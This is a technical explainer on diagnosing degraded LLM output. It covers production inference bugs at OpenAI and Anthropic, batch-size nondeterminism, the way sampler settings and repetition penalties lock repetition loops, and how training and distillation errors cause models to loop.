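On February 20, 2024, ChatGPT began to give nonsensical answers. Gizmodo quoted a user who said that replies began normally and then "devolve into nonsense". Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT Has Been Losing Its Mind and No One Seems to Know Why* describes an answer that ended by repeating "Happy listening!" nonstop, which looks like an ordinary repetition loop. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) attributes the failure to an optimization that made low-level code return wrong results in certain GPU configurations. According to its status log, OpenAI had identified the issue seven minutes after it announced an investigation, but the log doesn't include how.

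The second incident took much longer to resolve. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes three overlapping faults that affected its Claude models:

| Cause | Symptom | Period in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The system sent some short requests to servers meant for contexts of a million tokens | Degraded answers | From August 5; fix deployed September 4 and complete on Anthropic's own platforms by September 16 |
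| A misconfiguration gave high probabilities to tokens that should have been rare | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, syntax errors in code | August 25 to September 2 |
| A compiler bug corrupted the search for the most probable tokens | The best token sometimes disappeared from the candidates | From late August; rolled back September 4 for Haiku 3.5 and September 12 for Opus 3 |

The routing fault at first affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, but a change in load balancing raised this to 16% in the worst hour. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had persistent problems while others had none. A user who opened a new conversation might have reached the right server and wrongly blamed the old context.

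User reports led Anthropic to investigate. Its own evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. The compiler bug was especially hard to find because it appeared only at certain batch sizes and changed when engineers turned on debugging tools. A December 2024 workaround for a related problem also hid it until engineers removed the workaround in August. They isolated the faulty operation in a short program, which gave correct results on ordinary processors but not on Google's TPU chips.

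In spring 2026 users complained again, this time mainly about the coding assistant Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three product changes and reports that the underlying model service was unaffected. The first, in force from March 4 to April 7, lowered the default reasoning effort. The second was meant to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but from March 26 to April 10 a bug cleared it on every later turn, and Claude seemed "forgetful and repetitive". The third, in force from April 16 to 20, added an instruction to keep answers short. Engineers found the effect of this instruction by removing lines from the system prompt and running a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop.

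The reasoning bug took over a week to find. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. Printing the full context would have shown the missing reasoning. Comparing log-probabilities would not have revealed the bug, because the model was responding correctly to a damaged context.

### Why identical settings can give different outputs

A server that works correctly can still give different answers to the same prompt under greedy decoding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change a sum. With three significant digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because rounding removes each 0.4. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 101.

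Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) explains why the order varies. The low-level code that runs a language model normally gives identical results for identical batches, but it divides its sums differently at different batch sizes, and the batch size depends on how many other people are using the server. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also identifies varying batch size as the largest source of these differences.

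The differences are tiny, but they can reverse the order of two nearly tied tokens, which changes the context for every later token. Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

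Long reasoning gives these differences more time to grow. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models with greedy decoding in 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. In the common 16-bit format BF16, a small reasoning model's accuracy on 30 competition problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the combinations. The length of its answers to the same problem typically varied by about 9,000 tokens. With 32-bit arithmetic, neither varied. An engineer who changed the GPUs and the checkpoint together could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of training.

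### Separating noise from a fault

To recognize a fault, the experimenter needs to know how much a sound system varies. Gu and colleagues estimate this with an error ratio:

R = ‖X_T − Y_R‖ / (‖X_R − Y_R‖ + ε)

X_T is the output of one component of the production system, X_R is the reference's output at the same low precision, and Y_R is the reference's output at full precision. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. If rounding moves the reference by 0.02 and production differs from the full-precision result by 0.022, the ratio is about 1.1, which is normal. If production instead differs by 0.2, the ratio is about 10. In their tests, 99% of sound components had ratios below 1.41 and faulty ones had ratios from 3.13 to over 1,000, so they set the threshold at 1.5. The same method could work for log-probabilities, but it would need its own threshold.

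Karvonen and colleagues instead measured the normal range of δ by running correct configurations on different hardware and software. In these runs, only about one token in 1,000 had a δ above roughly 0.2 for Qwen3-8B. With 4-bit weights, one token in 100 had a δ above 1.36. The choice of reference still matters, because for a larger Qwen model, the Transformers version differed from vLLM about as much as a version with compressed intermediate results did.

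Comparisons of generated text need repeated runs of the unchanged system as a baseline. These should preferably be interleaved with runs of the changed system, so that both run under the same server load. Yuan and colleagues recommend either sampling many runs and reporting error bars, or using 32-bit arithmetic for a single greedy run. In BF16, the standard deviation of the small reasoning model's average accuracy across configurations fell from 1.7 points with 16 sampled answers per problem to 0.4 points with 64.

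Another option is to make the server deterministic. When Thinking Machines Lab replaced the low-level code with versions that add numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the deterministic version took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. Turning off batching also works, but Gond, Kamath and colleagues warn in *LLM-42* that it severely reduces the number of requests a server can handle. Either slowdown may be acceptable for a short diagnostic run. A deterministic server still needs the comparison with a reference, because it also reproduces its own faults exactly.

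## Why a repetition loop does not end, and when the sampler is the reason

If a model repeats one line until the token limit and the serving software is working correctly, the cause is in the weights, the context or the sampler settings. Why the model started repeating itself is a separate question from why it did not stop. The sampler can determine whether a loop ends after two or three copies or runs for thousands of tokens.

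### Each copy makes the next one more likely

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured how repetition changes a model's predictions. They trained a 750-million-parameter model on Wikipedia articles, fed it sentences repeated 100 times, and recorded the probability of each token. For example, they compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". After a single copy, over 90% of tokens were more probable than they had been the first time. Further copies raised the average probability until it leveled off. This *self-reinforcement* occurred even in sentences of random tokens, but it was faster in sentences that were probable to begin with. Greedy decoding favors probable text, so its output is especially prone to self-reinforcement.

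Chen and Wang repeated the measurement on eleven newer models with 1.5 to 9 billion weights, using up to 200 copies of English and Chinese sentences. They report log-odds, ln(q/(1 − q)), where q is the probability of the token that continues the loop. After 200 copies, the median log-odds ranged from 6 for Llama-3.2-3B to 18 for Gemma-2-9B, so the chance of leaving the loop at a typical token ranged from about 1 in 400 to 1 in 66 million.

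The effect may come from attention, the operation a model uses to draw on earlier tokens. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *LoopGuard* that some parts of the attention mechanism concentrate on the most recent repeated text. They built a program that detects a loop, deletes the repeated text from the model's stored intermediate results and thins out the older context. On prompts designed to cause loops, this lowered the share of looping runs by over 90 percentage points. The program did not change the model's weights, which suggests that the repeated text was keeping the loops going.

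### The probability that a loop survives

Random sampling normally leads to many possible texts, but as long as a loop continues, there is only one. The experimenter knows every future context in advance and can calculate the loop's chance of survival without generating anything. Let q_{n,l} be the probability, after the sampler has done its work, of the l-th token of the repeated span when n copies are already in the context. The probability of completing one more copy is the product over the span's tokens:

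Q_n = Π_l q_{n,l}

Starting from k copies, the probability of at least m more is

P(at least m more copies) = Q_k × Q_{k+1} × … × Q_{k+m−1}

The experimenter gets the model's probabilities by teacher forcing on the original context followed by many copies of the span, then applies the sampler's rules to them. The formula predicted a survival rate of 0.786, and Chen and Wang observed 0.789 in actual sampling.

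Suppose a loop has ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.95. Without truncation, the probability of another copy is 0.95^10, or about 0.60, and the expected number of further copies is 0.60/0.40, or about 1.5. With top-p at 0.9, each loop token exceeds the threshold by itself, so the sampler removes every alternative and rescales the loop token's probability to 1. The probability of another copy is then also 1, which produces a *locked loop*, one that never ends.

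A lock requires every token in the span to be the only candidate left after truncation. If one of the ten tokens had a probability of 0.85 and its strongest rival had 0.10, top-p at 0.9 would keep both. The loop token's rescaled probability would be 0.85/0.95, or 0.89, and the loop would last another 8.5 copies on average. At each step, the chance of staying in the loop is the loop token's share of the probability left after truncation. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) derives the same fraction in a study of compressed models.

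This share matters so much because, according to Lee and colleagues, the probability of a long loop is at most the chance of entering one times pⁿ, where p is the highest per-step chance of staying in the loop and n is the number of steps. Halving the chance of entry halves this limit, while lowering p from 0.99 to 0.95 reduces it about 60-fold over 100 steps.

### When the sampler removes the exit

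Chen and Wang derive exact conditions for a lock at a single position. Here q is the model's original probability for the loop token, and r is its original probability for the most likely other token.

| Sampler | The loop token is the only candidate when |
|---|---|
| Temperature only | Never |
| Top-p with threshold π above 0.5 | q ≥ π |
| Min-p with fraction β | r < βq |
| Greedy decoding | q > r |

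Suppose the token that continues the loop has probability q, and the next most likely token has probability r. If q is 0.92 and r is 0.07, top-p at 0.9 locks the position, meaning it removes every token except the one that continues the loop. Min-p at 0.05 does not lock it, because r is above the cutoff of 0.046 (0.05 × 0.92). If q is 0.85 and r is 0.04, min-p locks the position because r is below the cutoff of 0.0425, but top-p does not because q is below 0.9. Greedy decoding locks the position in both cases. NVIDIA's *Qwen3 8B Instruct* page warns that greedy decoding can cause endless repetition, and recommends a temperature of 0.6 with top-p at 0.95. Those settings make a lock harder to reach but still allow one.

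Temperature affects locking only if the software applies it before truncation. In that order, at a temperature of 0.7, a probability of 0.823 is enough to guarantee a lock under top-p at 0.9. If truncation comes first, it removes the alternatives and no temperature can restore them. llama.cpp truncates first, and its default settings include top-p at 0.95 and min-p at 0.05, according to Debian's *llama-server* manual. An engineer who raises the temperature on such a server and sees no change might conclude that the sampler is not involved, even though truncation has locked the loop. Turning truncation off is a better test of whether the sampler is responsible.

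To find out how often locks occur, Chen and Wang tested 150 repeated spans on each of their eleven models. The spans included ordinary sentences and hand-written dialogue, list items and code. They counted a span as locked if every token was the only candidate in all of the last ten copies measured, which usually ended at the 200th. Without truncation, no span locked on any model. Top-p at 0.9 locked between 71% and 100% of spans, depending on the model, and min-p at 0.1 locked between 85% and 100%. In half of the sentences, every token had reached a probability of 0.9 after 5 to 71 copies.

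These percentages describe loops that the experimenters wrote into the context. They do not measure how often a model starts a loop, or how often a loop lasts long enough to lock.

### Loops that are long but not locked

A loop can also fill the whole output without being locked. The table shows what happens to the ten-token loop without truncation as its tokens become more probable.

| Probability of each loop token | Expected further copies | Chance of lasting 3,000 more tokens |
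|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.5 | Practically zero |
| 0.99 | 9.5 | Practically zero |
| 0.999 | 99 | 5% |
| 0.9999 | 999 | 74% |

A low temperature moves a loop down this table because it makes the loop token more probable. If that token has a probability of 0.99 at temperature 1 and only one rival, its odds are 99 to 1. A temperature of 0.6 raises the odds to about 2,100 to 1, and the chance that the loop lasts 3,000 tokens rises from practically zero to 24%.

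Chen and Wang found many such loops when they let models write freely. They gave Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B a set of 24 prompts asking for structured output, such as JSON records, tables, logs and lists, and drew 15 responses to each prompt, with a limit of 3,000 tokens per response.

| Settings | Qwen3-4B: loops that reached the limit | Llama-3.1-8B: loops that reached the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' defaults: temperature 0.6 with truncation | 59 of 360 | 54 of 360 |
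| Temperature 0.6, no truncation | 53 of 360 | 40 of 360 |
| Temperature 1, no truncation | 24 of 360 | 0 of 360 |

With truncation turned off, no loop could lock, yet most of the loops remained. The reductions of 6 and 14 loops are small enough to be due to chance, especially as the responses come from only 24 prompts. Raising the temperature to 1 had a much larger effect, eliminating the long loops on Llama and more than halving them on Qwen. The sampler was therefore an important cause, mainly because of its low temperature. The 24 loops that remained on Qwen occurred without truncation or a low temperature.

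Sampling at temperature 1 is not always an acceptable fix. Llama produced on average 66% of the requested items with its default settings but only 47% at temperature 1 without truncation. Qwen's share rose from 34% to 40% with the same change.

### Penalties with and without a limit

A repetition penalty can end a loop by lowering the logit of the token that would continue it. Lowering that logit by d divides the token's odds against an unpenalized token by exp(d). Whether this is enough to end the loop depends on whether d keeps growing as the loop continues.

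A *presence penalty* subtracts a fixed amount from the logit of any token that has already appeared, however often it has appeared. If a loop token has a probability of 0.99 and its rivals have not yet appeared, a penalty of 1 lowers that probability to 0.973, and top-p at 0.9 still removes every other token. A penalty with an upper limit only raises the probability at which the sampler is certain to choose the loop token. With top-p at 0.9, penalties of 1, 2 and 3 raise this threshold from 0.9 to 0.961, 0.985 and 0.9945, and self-reinforcement often pushes the loop token's probability above these values.

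A *frequency penalty* lowers a token's score by a set amount for each earlier occurrence, so it grows with every copy of the loop if it covers the whole context. But the penalties in llama.cpp cover only the last 64 tokens by default. A 16-token loop fits into that window four times, so the frequency penalty on a token that appears once per copy never exceeds four times that amount.

Chen and Wang compared these penalties on the same 150 spans with top-p at 0.9. On ten of the eleven models, a presence penalty of 1 left 77% to 100% of spans locked, and a frequency penalty of 0.5 with the 64-token window left 56% to 99% locked. On Gemma-2-2B, the figures were 19% and 15%. When the frequency penalty covered the full context, no span was locked at the end, but temporary locks still occurred, as late as the 86th copy on Qwen3-8B. The frequency penalty also discourages legitimate reuse. At a setting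 of 0.1 with a 4,096-token window, it left only six or seven loops at the limit on each model that wrote freely, but Llama's share of requested items fell from 66% to 43%.

Wang and colleagues' results with their banking-code system fit this account. A presence penalty of 1.2 stopped the model from repeating business rules but not method names or the closing lines of diagrams. Beam search, which tracks several candidate texts at once, stopped all three kinds of loop, but only with a setting that ended the search once five candidates were complete. With that setting off, 60% of runs still repeated.

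The most common repetition penalty is multiplicative. For tokens that have already appeared, it divides positive logits by a number such as 1.3 and multiplies negative ones by it. Hollows (2026), in *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*, points out that the zero point of the logits is arbitrary, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose the loop token has a logit of 10 and an unused rival has 7. The penalty lowers the loop token to 7.7, which is still ahead. If all the model's logits were higher by 10, the penalty would lower the loop token from 20 to 15.4, behind the rival's 17. The same setting therefore has different strengths on different models. In Hollows's tests with a penalty of 1.3, shifting the logits this way changed 58% to 96% of the tokens that greedy decoding chose.

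The penalty can also damage structured text, which has to reuse quotation marks, commas and brackets. Hollows had a coding model write JSON objects for 200 real-world specifications. A penalty of 1.3 cut the share of valid outputs from 97% to 23%, while a penalty of 1.1 cut it only to 95.5%. Someone who adds a strong penalty to stop a loop may cause new errors that are easily mistaken for a weakness in the model.

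### DRY and its weakness on structured text

The DRY sampler, short for "Don't Repeat Yourself", penalizes repeated sequences instead of repeated tokens. At each step, it looks for earlier places where the most recent tokens already occurred in the same order. If a candidate token would continue a match of n tokens, DRY subtracts

d = λ × b^(n − a)

from its logit, provided that n is at least a. With the usual settings of λ = 0.8, b = 1.75 and a = 2, a two-token match costs 0.8 and a ten-token match costs 70. In a long verbatim loop the match keeps growing, so the penalty soon overwhelms any preference for the loop. It is off by default in llama.cpp, and its default window is 64 tokens, so the previous copy of a longer loop would be out of reach.

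*Don't Repeat Yourself* (Weidmann, Roush and colleagues, 2026) tested DRY on three models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights. The new token extended a repeat of at least four tokens in 12.4% of steps without DRY, 6.5% with DRY, and 12.1% with a control that applied penalties equally often but to random tokens. The benefit therefore came from matching the sequences. The outputs had at most 256 tokens and were sampled at temperature 1 without truncation. No loop could lock under those conditions, so the result is little evidence about loops that run for thousands of tokens.

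Some text has to repeat, such as the field names in a list of records. DRY therefore uses *sequence breakers*, which by default are newlines, colons, quotation marks and asterisks. A match cannot extend across a breaker, and DRY never penalizes the breakers themselves. Weidmann and colleagues found that, on structured prompts, DRY penalized a token that the format required at 28.4% of steps without breakers and 1.2% with them.

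Chen and Wang showed that this protection also limits the penalty. If the longest stretch without a breaker in the repeated span is g tokens, the match can never exceed g − 1 tokens, however many times the span repeats. With the usual settings, the penalty is at most 4.3 for g = 6, 7.5 for g = 7 and 13.1 for g = 8. JSON records, short lines and quoted dialogue often have only a few tokens between breakers, so a strongly reinforced loop can continue despite the penalty.

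To test this, Chen and Wang inserted colons into ordinary sentences at regular intervals. Of the spans that top-p had locked, 61% stayed locked under DRY with a colon every six tokens, but only 0.2% did with one every eight. When they used semicolons, which are not breakers, DRY unlocked all 2,843 spans.

The same pattern appeared when six models wrote freely. With default samplers, 233 loops had either no breaker or a stretch of at least eight tokens between breakers, and 215 had only shorter stretches. With DRY, there were no loops of the first kind but still 199 of the second.

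### The count term and the cost of DRY

A simple solution is to remove the breakers. This eliminated the loops on Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, but the share of valid JSON fell from 31% to 18% on Qwen and from 27% to 11% on Llama. Chen and Wang instead propose a *count term*. It counts how often the last 24 tokens have already appeared in the same order, followed by the same candidate token. From the second such occurrence, it applies a penalty of

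d = λ × 3^(c − 2)

where c is the count. Breakers don't interrupt the count, and the penalty applies to them too. In a 12-token loop, the penalty is at least 7.2 after six copies and 65 after eight. Growth stops only when the copies fill the 4,096-token window.

Of 1,800 structured responses from five models, 167 contained a loop when DRY was used alone, and 150 of those reached the token limit. Adding the count term reduced the number with loops to 34, none of which reached the limit. With the count term but without DRY's own penalty, 92 responses contained a loop and one of those reached the limit.

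DRY lowered accuracy on mathematics, which is a good reason to consider the count term alone. GSM8K contains school problems, and MATH-500 contains harder competition problems.

| Model and test | Default sampler | With DRY | Change from default with the count term alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 94.4% | 91.9% | −0.6 points |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 83.0% | 68.8% | +0.2 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 83.4% | 78.3% | −0.2 points |
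| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 50.2% | 38.8% | −1.0 points |

The losses from DRY range from 2.5 to 14.2 points. Mathematical derivations often repeat expressions, and DRY penalizes this repetition. In one case, Qwen correctly derived (a + 5)(b + 2) but gave (a + 5)(a + 2) as its final answer. On MATH-500, Qwen's responses ran to the token limit on 58 of the 85 problems it lost with DRY.

Weidmann and colleagues found no such drop in accuracy. Llama-3-70B scored 92.1% on GSM8K without DRY and 92.0% with it. Their model was much larger, their problems were easier, and DRY looked back 1,024 tokens instead of 4,096. The shorter window explains only part of the difference, because Qwen3-4B with a 1,024-token window still scored 9.2 points below its default on MATH-500. No one has yet tested DRY on a large model with the harder problems, so it is unclear how much the drop shrinks in larger models.

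Both methods also interfere with repetition that the user wants. Chen and Wang asked for exact copies of a text in 160 responses per model. With the default samplers, Qwen succeeded 126 times and Llama 120 times. With DRY, they succeeded 29 and 17 times, and with the count term alone, 76 and 62 times.

Another drawback of a growing penalty is that it ends almost any verbatim loop, whatever sustained it, so ending a loop this way does little to identify the cause. Penalties should be off during the test unless they were part of the settings that produced the fault.

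### How to read the test

The experimenter starts with the context just after the third copy and appends enough further copies to reach the token limit. They then calculate the survival product twice, once with the production settings, including their order and any penalties, and once with the same temperature but no truncation.

| Result | How to recognize it | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Locked | Under the production settings, every loop token becomes the only candidate and stays so | The sampler has removed the exit, and a different random seed will not help once the lock has set in |
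| Merely long | Alternatives remain, but the loop still has a substantial chance of reaching the limit | The exit exists but is improbable, because of the temperature, the weights or the context |
| Neither | The loop should almost always end early | A single long loop may be chance, but frequent ones point to different settings on the server or to copies that are not exact |

The second calculation matters when the loop is locked. If the chance of reaching the limit falls from 100% to 2% without truncation, truncation is the reason the loop doesn't end. If it falls only to 74%, as for the ten-token loop at 0.9999, turning truncation off usually wouldn't help. A third calculation at temperature 1 shows how much of the remaining chance is due to the temperature.

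If you cannot read the probabilities, you can estimate the same quantities from reruns, provided the service can continue a partly written answer. This means cutting the output after the third copy and generating at least 20 continuations under each of the three settings. Reruns are also necessary for loops that change a number or a word in each copy, because the survival product covers only exact repetition. If most continuations still loop to the length limit at temperature 1, without truncation or penalties, the cause must be in the weights or the context.

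## What started the loop: the training, the model or the prompt

Whether a model enters a loop can depend on very few tokens. Lee and colleagues generated 1,000 texts with a Llama model, replaced the first two tokens of each loop with other highly probable ones, and let the model continue. The share of looping texts fell from 26.6% to 10.8% with greedy decoding and from 5.9% to 0.7% with top-p sampling. The greedy result is better evidence because, with top-p sampling, a new random sample might have avoided the loop even without the replacement.

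The model's preference for those tokens may have come from imperfect learning of its training material, repetition in that material, weights damaged by compression, or a prompt that made repetition likely.

### Which models loop, and on which problems

Pipis and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on 60 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students. They used six temperatures from 0 to 1, no repetition penalty and a limit of 30,000 tokens. All nine models looped at temperature 0 (greedy decoding) and looped less as the temperature rose.

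| Model | Responses that looped at temperature 0 |
|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, 7B and 32B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs | 76%, 49% and 37% |
| Llama 8B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs | 54% |
| OpenThinker3 1.5B and 7B | 30% and 10% |
| QwQ-32B, the teacher of both OpenThinker3 models | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning and Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 43% and 45% |

The OpenThinker3 models are *distilled*, meaning they were trained on text written by a larger teacher model, QwQ-32B. A perfect copy of the teacher would loop in 4% of its responses, but the 1.5B student looped in 30%. Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a key cause of loops.

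The models also looped more on harder problems. The researchers ranked the problems by each model's accuracy at temperature 0.8, then compared looping at temperature 0. The 1.5B student looped in 51% of its responses to the 20 hardest problems and 13% of its responses to the 20 easiest. Loops are rare at 0.8, so they had little effect on the ranking.

The Phi-4 models were an exception, because they looped more on easy problems. They often looped after finding and presenting the answer, endlessly repeating sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text," and they reached this stage more often when the problem was easy. An engineer who sees this pattern should check the probability of the end token before looking for a problem in the reasoning.

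### A hard step next to an easy one

Pipis and colleagues propose two ways that errors in learning cause loops. In one, a student learns from a teacher that takes the correct next step in a proof 70% of the time and restates an earlier fact 30% of the time. Restating is easy to learn, but the correct step differs from problem to problem, and the student may be unable to tell which of several candidates is correct.

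Let p be the teacher's probability of the easy step and n the number of candidates that the student cannot tell apart, each correct equally often. If q_0 is the student's probability of the easy step and q_i its probability of candidate i, the average training loss is

L = −p ln q_0 − ((1 − p)/n) × Σ_i ln q_i

The probabilities must add up to 1, and the loss is lowest when

q_0 = p and q_i = (1 − p)/n

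With p = 0.30 and five candidates, the student assigns a probability of 0.30 to restating and 0.14 to each candidate. The candidates total 0.70, but greedy decoding picks the most probable single step, so the student restates. The probabilities are the same at the next step, so it restates again. The teacher would have moved on, because it assigns 0.70 to the one correct step. Restating is the student's most probable step whenever the number of candidates, n, is greater than (1 − p)/p. That threshold is 2.33 here, so three indistinguishable candidates are enough.

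To test this, the researchers trained a network with 85 million weights to find its way through small graphs. Each graph had a start node that led to a junction with five branches, only one of which led to the goal. The training examples moved toward the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. The network learned every move except the choice of branch. With greedy decoding, it mostly moved back and forth between the start and the junction. It reached the goal in only 5.5% of graphs, although picking a branch at random would succeed in 20%.

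Shorter branches made the choice easier to learn, and the loops disappeared, but they returned when the researchers trained smaller networks on these branches. The original 12-layer network never went back to the start under greedy decoding, but a 2-layer network went back about 10 times per graph and a 1-layer network about 53 times. This may explain why small language models loop more than large ones trained on the same data.

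These figures come from a corrected version of the paper. A reader had found an error in how the graph experiments handled padding, so the researchers retrained the affected networks. Their main conclusions did not change, and the error did not affect the tests of open models.

### An error that recurs

A model can also loop when no step is hard to learn. In a second graph experiment, each training example followed a randomly chosen branch to its end and, if the goal was not there, returned to the start and repeated the random choice. A model that learned this perfectly would give each branch a probability of 0.2. The trained network came close, but it gave some branches slightly higher probabilities than others, and greedy decoding turns even a tiny difference into a fixed choice.

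The network's first choice also stayed the same on 80% of consecutive visits to the junction, so it kept exploring the same wrong branches. Its second choice stayed the same on 60%. Greedy decoding never takes the second choice, so copying earlier decisions cannot alone explain why the second choice persisted.

The network reached the goal in 44% of graphs with greedy decoding and in about 99% at every higher temperature tested. Lowering the probability of each already visited branch by 0.1 in the training examples also worked. The network trained on those examples never revisited a branch under greedy decoding and always reached the goal.

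The small OpenThinker3 model kept repeating a mistaken argument on a problem about numbers divisible by 22. The repetition fits this pattern, because each new attempt led back to the same contradiction.

### What a temperature sweep can show

The student with five indistinguishable candidates shows why a higher temperature may be only a stopgap:

| Temperature | Restates | Takes the correct step | Takes a wrong step |
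|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.56 |

At higher temperatures, the student restates less often and gets out of the loop, but only one in five of its other steps is correct at any temperature.

The graph experiments show the difference between large and small errors. In one version of the hard task, the training examples sometimes tried wrong branches. At temperature 1, the network's answers in that version averaged 67.4 tokens, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner, and the network reached the goal in about 72% of graphs. In the experiment with recurring small errors, the two average lengths were almost equal, at 29.6 and 29.9 tokens.

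A temperature sweep should therefore record length and accuracy as well as the looping rate. The experimenter runs the same prompts at temperatures from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.2, with truncation and penalties off. If the loops disappear and the answers become as short and accurate as a stronger model's, the errors are probably small and a higher temperature may be an adequate fix. If the loops disappear but the answers stay long or wrong, the model still has trouble choosing the next step. A looping rate that does not change at all suggests the temperature setting never reached the sampler. The sweep cannot test for mode collapse, because temperature also changes how much separate answers vary.

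### Handing the text to a stronger model

The next step is to let a stronger model continue the text, as Pipis and colleagues did with the letter-pairing problem described earlier. They cut the small OpenThinker3 model's work at three points and, from each point, generated five greedy continuations with that model and five with the stronger QwQ-32B. They also sampled 50 continuations from each model at temperatures of 0.7 and 1, and had GPT-5 judge whether the samples made progress.

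| Where they cut the text | Greedy continuations | Progress at 0.7: student, teacher | Progress at 1: student, teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter-pairing problem, at the start of the final loop | Student looped every time, teacher never | 1 and 34 of 50 | 8 and 32 of 50 |
| Divisibility problem, at the first contradiction | Student looped every time, teacher never | 19 and 50 of 50 | 21 and 48 of 50 |
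| Divisibility problem, at the start of the final loop | Both looped every time | 10 and 34 of 50 | 27 and 42 of 50 |

The first two cuts point to the student's weights as the cause of the loop. After the third cut, on the same problem, the teacher looped too. By then, the context contained several rounds of the student's failed reasoning. Pipis and colleagues suggest that this confused history may have caused the teacher's loop, although the teacher may also have learning errors of its own.

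Cutting the text after the loop has begun makes the test even less informative, because it then mostly measures the effect of repeated text, which usually makes a model repeat. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mismatch Matters*, gave teacher models text in which a student model was already looping, and the teachers continued the loop in 93% of cases under greedy decoding. Each extra copy of the repeated text also made the teacher's and student's predictions more alike, and 16 copies reduced the difference 63-fold.

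Yu and colleagues found that this agreement can also distort training. In *on-policy distillation*, the student generates a response and learns from the probability that the teacher assigns to each token. Once the student loops, the teacher assigns the repetition a high probability, so the student gets almost no correction. During training, the share of looping responses rose from 16.8% to 48.4%. The developers' training method increased the looping here, but Yu and colleagues only conjecture about why the loops emerged.

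The cut should therefore come before the first repetition, even a reworded one. The original model should also continue from the same point, as a control.

| Original model | Stronger model | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Loops again | Makes progress | The original model's weights contribute to the loop |
| Loops again | Loops | The context contributes, or both models have learned a similar error; an earlier cut may separate the two |
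| Makes progress | Makes progress | The first loop was chance, or the cut came too early |

### Loops of meaning

The right place to cut is hard to find because reasoning models often repeat an idea long before they repeat a sentence. *Speculative Acceptance Does Not Decay with Position* (2026) describes a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 that sometimes kept rechecking its work until it ran out of tokens. With greedy decoding, this happened on 46 problems, or 9.2% of the test set. Only five of those responses had substantial verbatim repetition near the end. An n-gram detector would have missed most of the others, but a length rule of 16,000 tokens or more found them all. However, a length rule also flags long answers that are still making progress.

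In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) looked for the start of such loops in the model's *hidden states*, the lists of numbers it computes internally for each token. They averaged these numbers over each sentence and used the averages to sort the sentences into 200 groups. In one loop they examined closely, the text began to cycle among the same few groups well before any sentence was repeated word for word. Words such as "But" and "Wait" became unusually frequent at this stage.

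The researchers then built an early warning system. A classifier gives each sentence a score x_i for how much its hidden states resemble those of a loop, and the program keeps a running total:

S_i = max(0, S_{i−1} + x_i − r)

Here r is the average score in normal reasoning. If r is 0.5 and four sentences score 0.2, 0.9, 0.8 and 1.0, the total after each sentence is 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.2. One high score has little effect, but a series of them pushes the total over the alarm threshold. Across eight models, the system caught 64% to 76% of loops in advance, on average 37 to 51 sentences before the verbatim repetition. It raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal responses. That is too many to stop responses automatically, but the alarms could help a reader decide where to cut a response.

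### Repetition in the training data

Besides learning errors, another proposed cause of loops is repetition in the training text (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2023, *Repetition In Repetition Out*). The researchers sorted the text in each of five datasets by its share of repeated word pairs, divided it into six parts of equal length, and trained a separate GPT-2 model on each part. Within every dataset, the models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text. Their outputs were over ten times as repetitive as the training data.

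They also fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers, and on instruction data that they built from Wikipedia articles.

| Fine-tuning data | Repeated pairs in the data | Repeated pairs in the output |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.8% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Alpaca and Wikipedia | 9.7% | 41.6% |
| Wikipedia | 10.3% | 54.1% |

The two datasets differ in more than repetition, so this comparison does not isolate the cause. In a third experiment, which comes closer, the researchers trained GPT-2 on complete datasets but randomly hid repeated phrases from the attention mechanism, so the model couldn't rely on them to predict the next word. The text was otherwise the same, and the models wrote much less repetitively. This shows that learning from repeated phrases contributes to loops. Deleting those phrases from the data might not work as well, because it would also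 remove legitimate text.

A few repetitive documents in the training data could help explain why loops reinforce themselves. When Pipis and colleagues made one in every 1,000 training examples an endless loop between the start and the junction, the network behaved almost normally at first. But once it had gone back a few times, the probability of going back again rose toward 1. At temperature 0.2, the average number of returns rose from 6 to 34.

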